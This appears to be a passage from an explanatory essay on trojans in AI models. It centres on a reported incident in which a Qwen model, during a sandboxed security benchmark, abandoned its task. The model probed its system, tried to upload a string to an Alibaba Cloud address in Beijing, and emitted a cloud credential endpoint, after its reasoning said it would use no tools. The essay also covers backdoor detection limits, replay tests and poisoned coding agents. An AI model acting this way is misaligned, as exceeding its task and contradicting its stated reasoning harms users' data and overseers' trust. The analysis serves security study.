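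The test came from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. The agent had to write a rule for detecting a certain kind of malicious download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that it instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

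Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet, so nothing got out. In *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on October 26, Cohere argues that running a downloaded model on one's own servers does not by itself keep data safe. Cohere had a commercial interest in the story because it sells models and private hosting to businesses that worry about this. It did not claim to have found a backdoor, and said it could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training.

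Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Cornelißen reported on October 27 that the company had still not commented and had not answered inquiries from two other news outlets.

Cohere's own results make an ordinary trojan less likely. The behavior occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls, and when Cohere reran the same prompt, the model wrote a correct detection rule. A trigger in that prompt should usually have worked the second time too. An attacker could have planted a trojan that rarely responds to its trigger, but such a trojan would be a poor way to steal from a particular target. It could still affect many users. Constantin notes that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week might have up to 100 such calls.

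To find out what had triggered the model, Cohere gave it the beginning of its own network command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model used 169.254.169.254, an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

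These percentages are hard to interpret because someone who supplies half of a network command can expect the model to finish it with a network address. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, that critics similarly objected that Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior instead of measuring how often it arises unprompted. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside those for other models given the same opening text.

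Sizov also reports a more innocent explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for completing tasks. If many of Alibaba's environments stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model may have learned to send files there by default. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's models had also picked up strange behaviors in training and sometimes tried to escape their sandboxes.

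The destination also fits this explanation. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the storage address did not exist. An attacker would presumably have set up somewhere to receive stolen data, and wanted something more valuable than a test string. The attempt is still a security problem because a stranger could register the address and receive whatever the model sends there.

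Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), for which it had replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. The destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). This is evidence against a simple planted instruction to contact one server, which should produce the same address each time. It suggests that the model was making up plausible addresses.

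The replays can't exclude a backdoor, though. Sixty-four attempts would very probably include any result that occurs more than about 5% of the time, but could easily miss a rarer one. The replays also started after the model had begun behaving oddly, so they reveal little about what caused it to do so. An unknown trigger could cause some other behavior that neither company has seen.

The incident probably did not involve a trojan, but it is a good test of the lesson from software. Suspicion arose from a blocked network connection, which an ordinary firewall would have recorded without any analysis of the model. Unlike a classifier, an agent can do much of its harm only by running commands, reading files or contacting servers, and the same requests expose software implants. Monitoring the surrounding system should therefore catch more trojans in agents than in classifiers. The cause of the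 incident is harder to establish because, although the weights have been public since August, nobody can look up in them why the model chose Beijing.

### The record of real cases

Some malicious models have reached the public, but the best-documented ones contain ordinary malware. Several file formats for networks can store program code along with the weights, and one of them, Python's pickle format, can run that code as soon as somebody opens the file. In 2024 the software security company JFrog scanned files uploaded to Hugging Face and reported about 100 models with harmful payloads, including one that gave the attacker control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog's success in finding malicious code is not evidence for or against weight inspection, because the attack works even if the network has no trojan. File formats that store only numbers prevent this attack, but they don't prevent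 trojans in the weights.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a confirmed malicious trojan in the learned weights of a deployed network. The known trojans come from experiments, competitions, or developers who announced them, as Gaperon's did. The age classifier that Liu and colleagues found suspicious is perhaps the closest case to a discovery in the wild, but they could not establish whether anyone had tampered with it. Without a record of discovered trojans like the one that exists for software implants, we can't yet use field experience to judge whether behavioral testing or weight inspection is better at finding them.

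The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such trojans are rare. Few buyers scan the networks they download, and a trojaned classifier's failure can look like an ordinary mistake. Even someone who suspects a trojan may be unable to prove it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares methods on a benchmark of poisoned language models, one of which has a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A company that found a suspicious model this way might stop using it, and the case would never become public.

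Attackers have more to gain from a trojan in a model that writes and runs code than from one that makes a model misread traffic signs. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can make a coding agent execute an attacker's commands on its user's computer. Such a trojan has to start a program or open a connection that the user's existing security software can detect, so the first confirmed case may well be discovered the way the XZ backdoor was.
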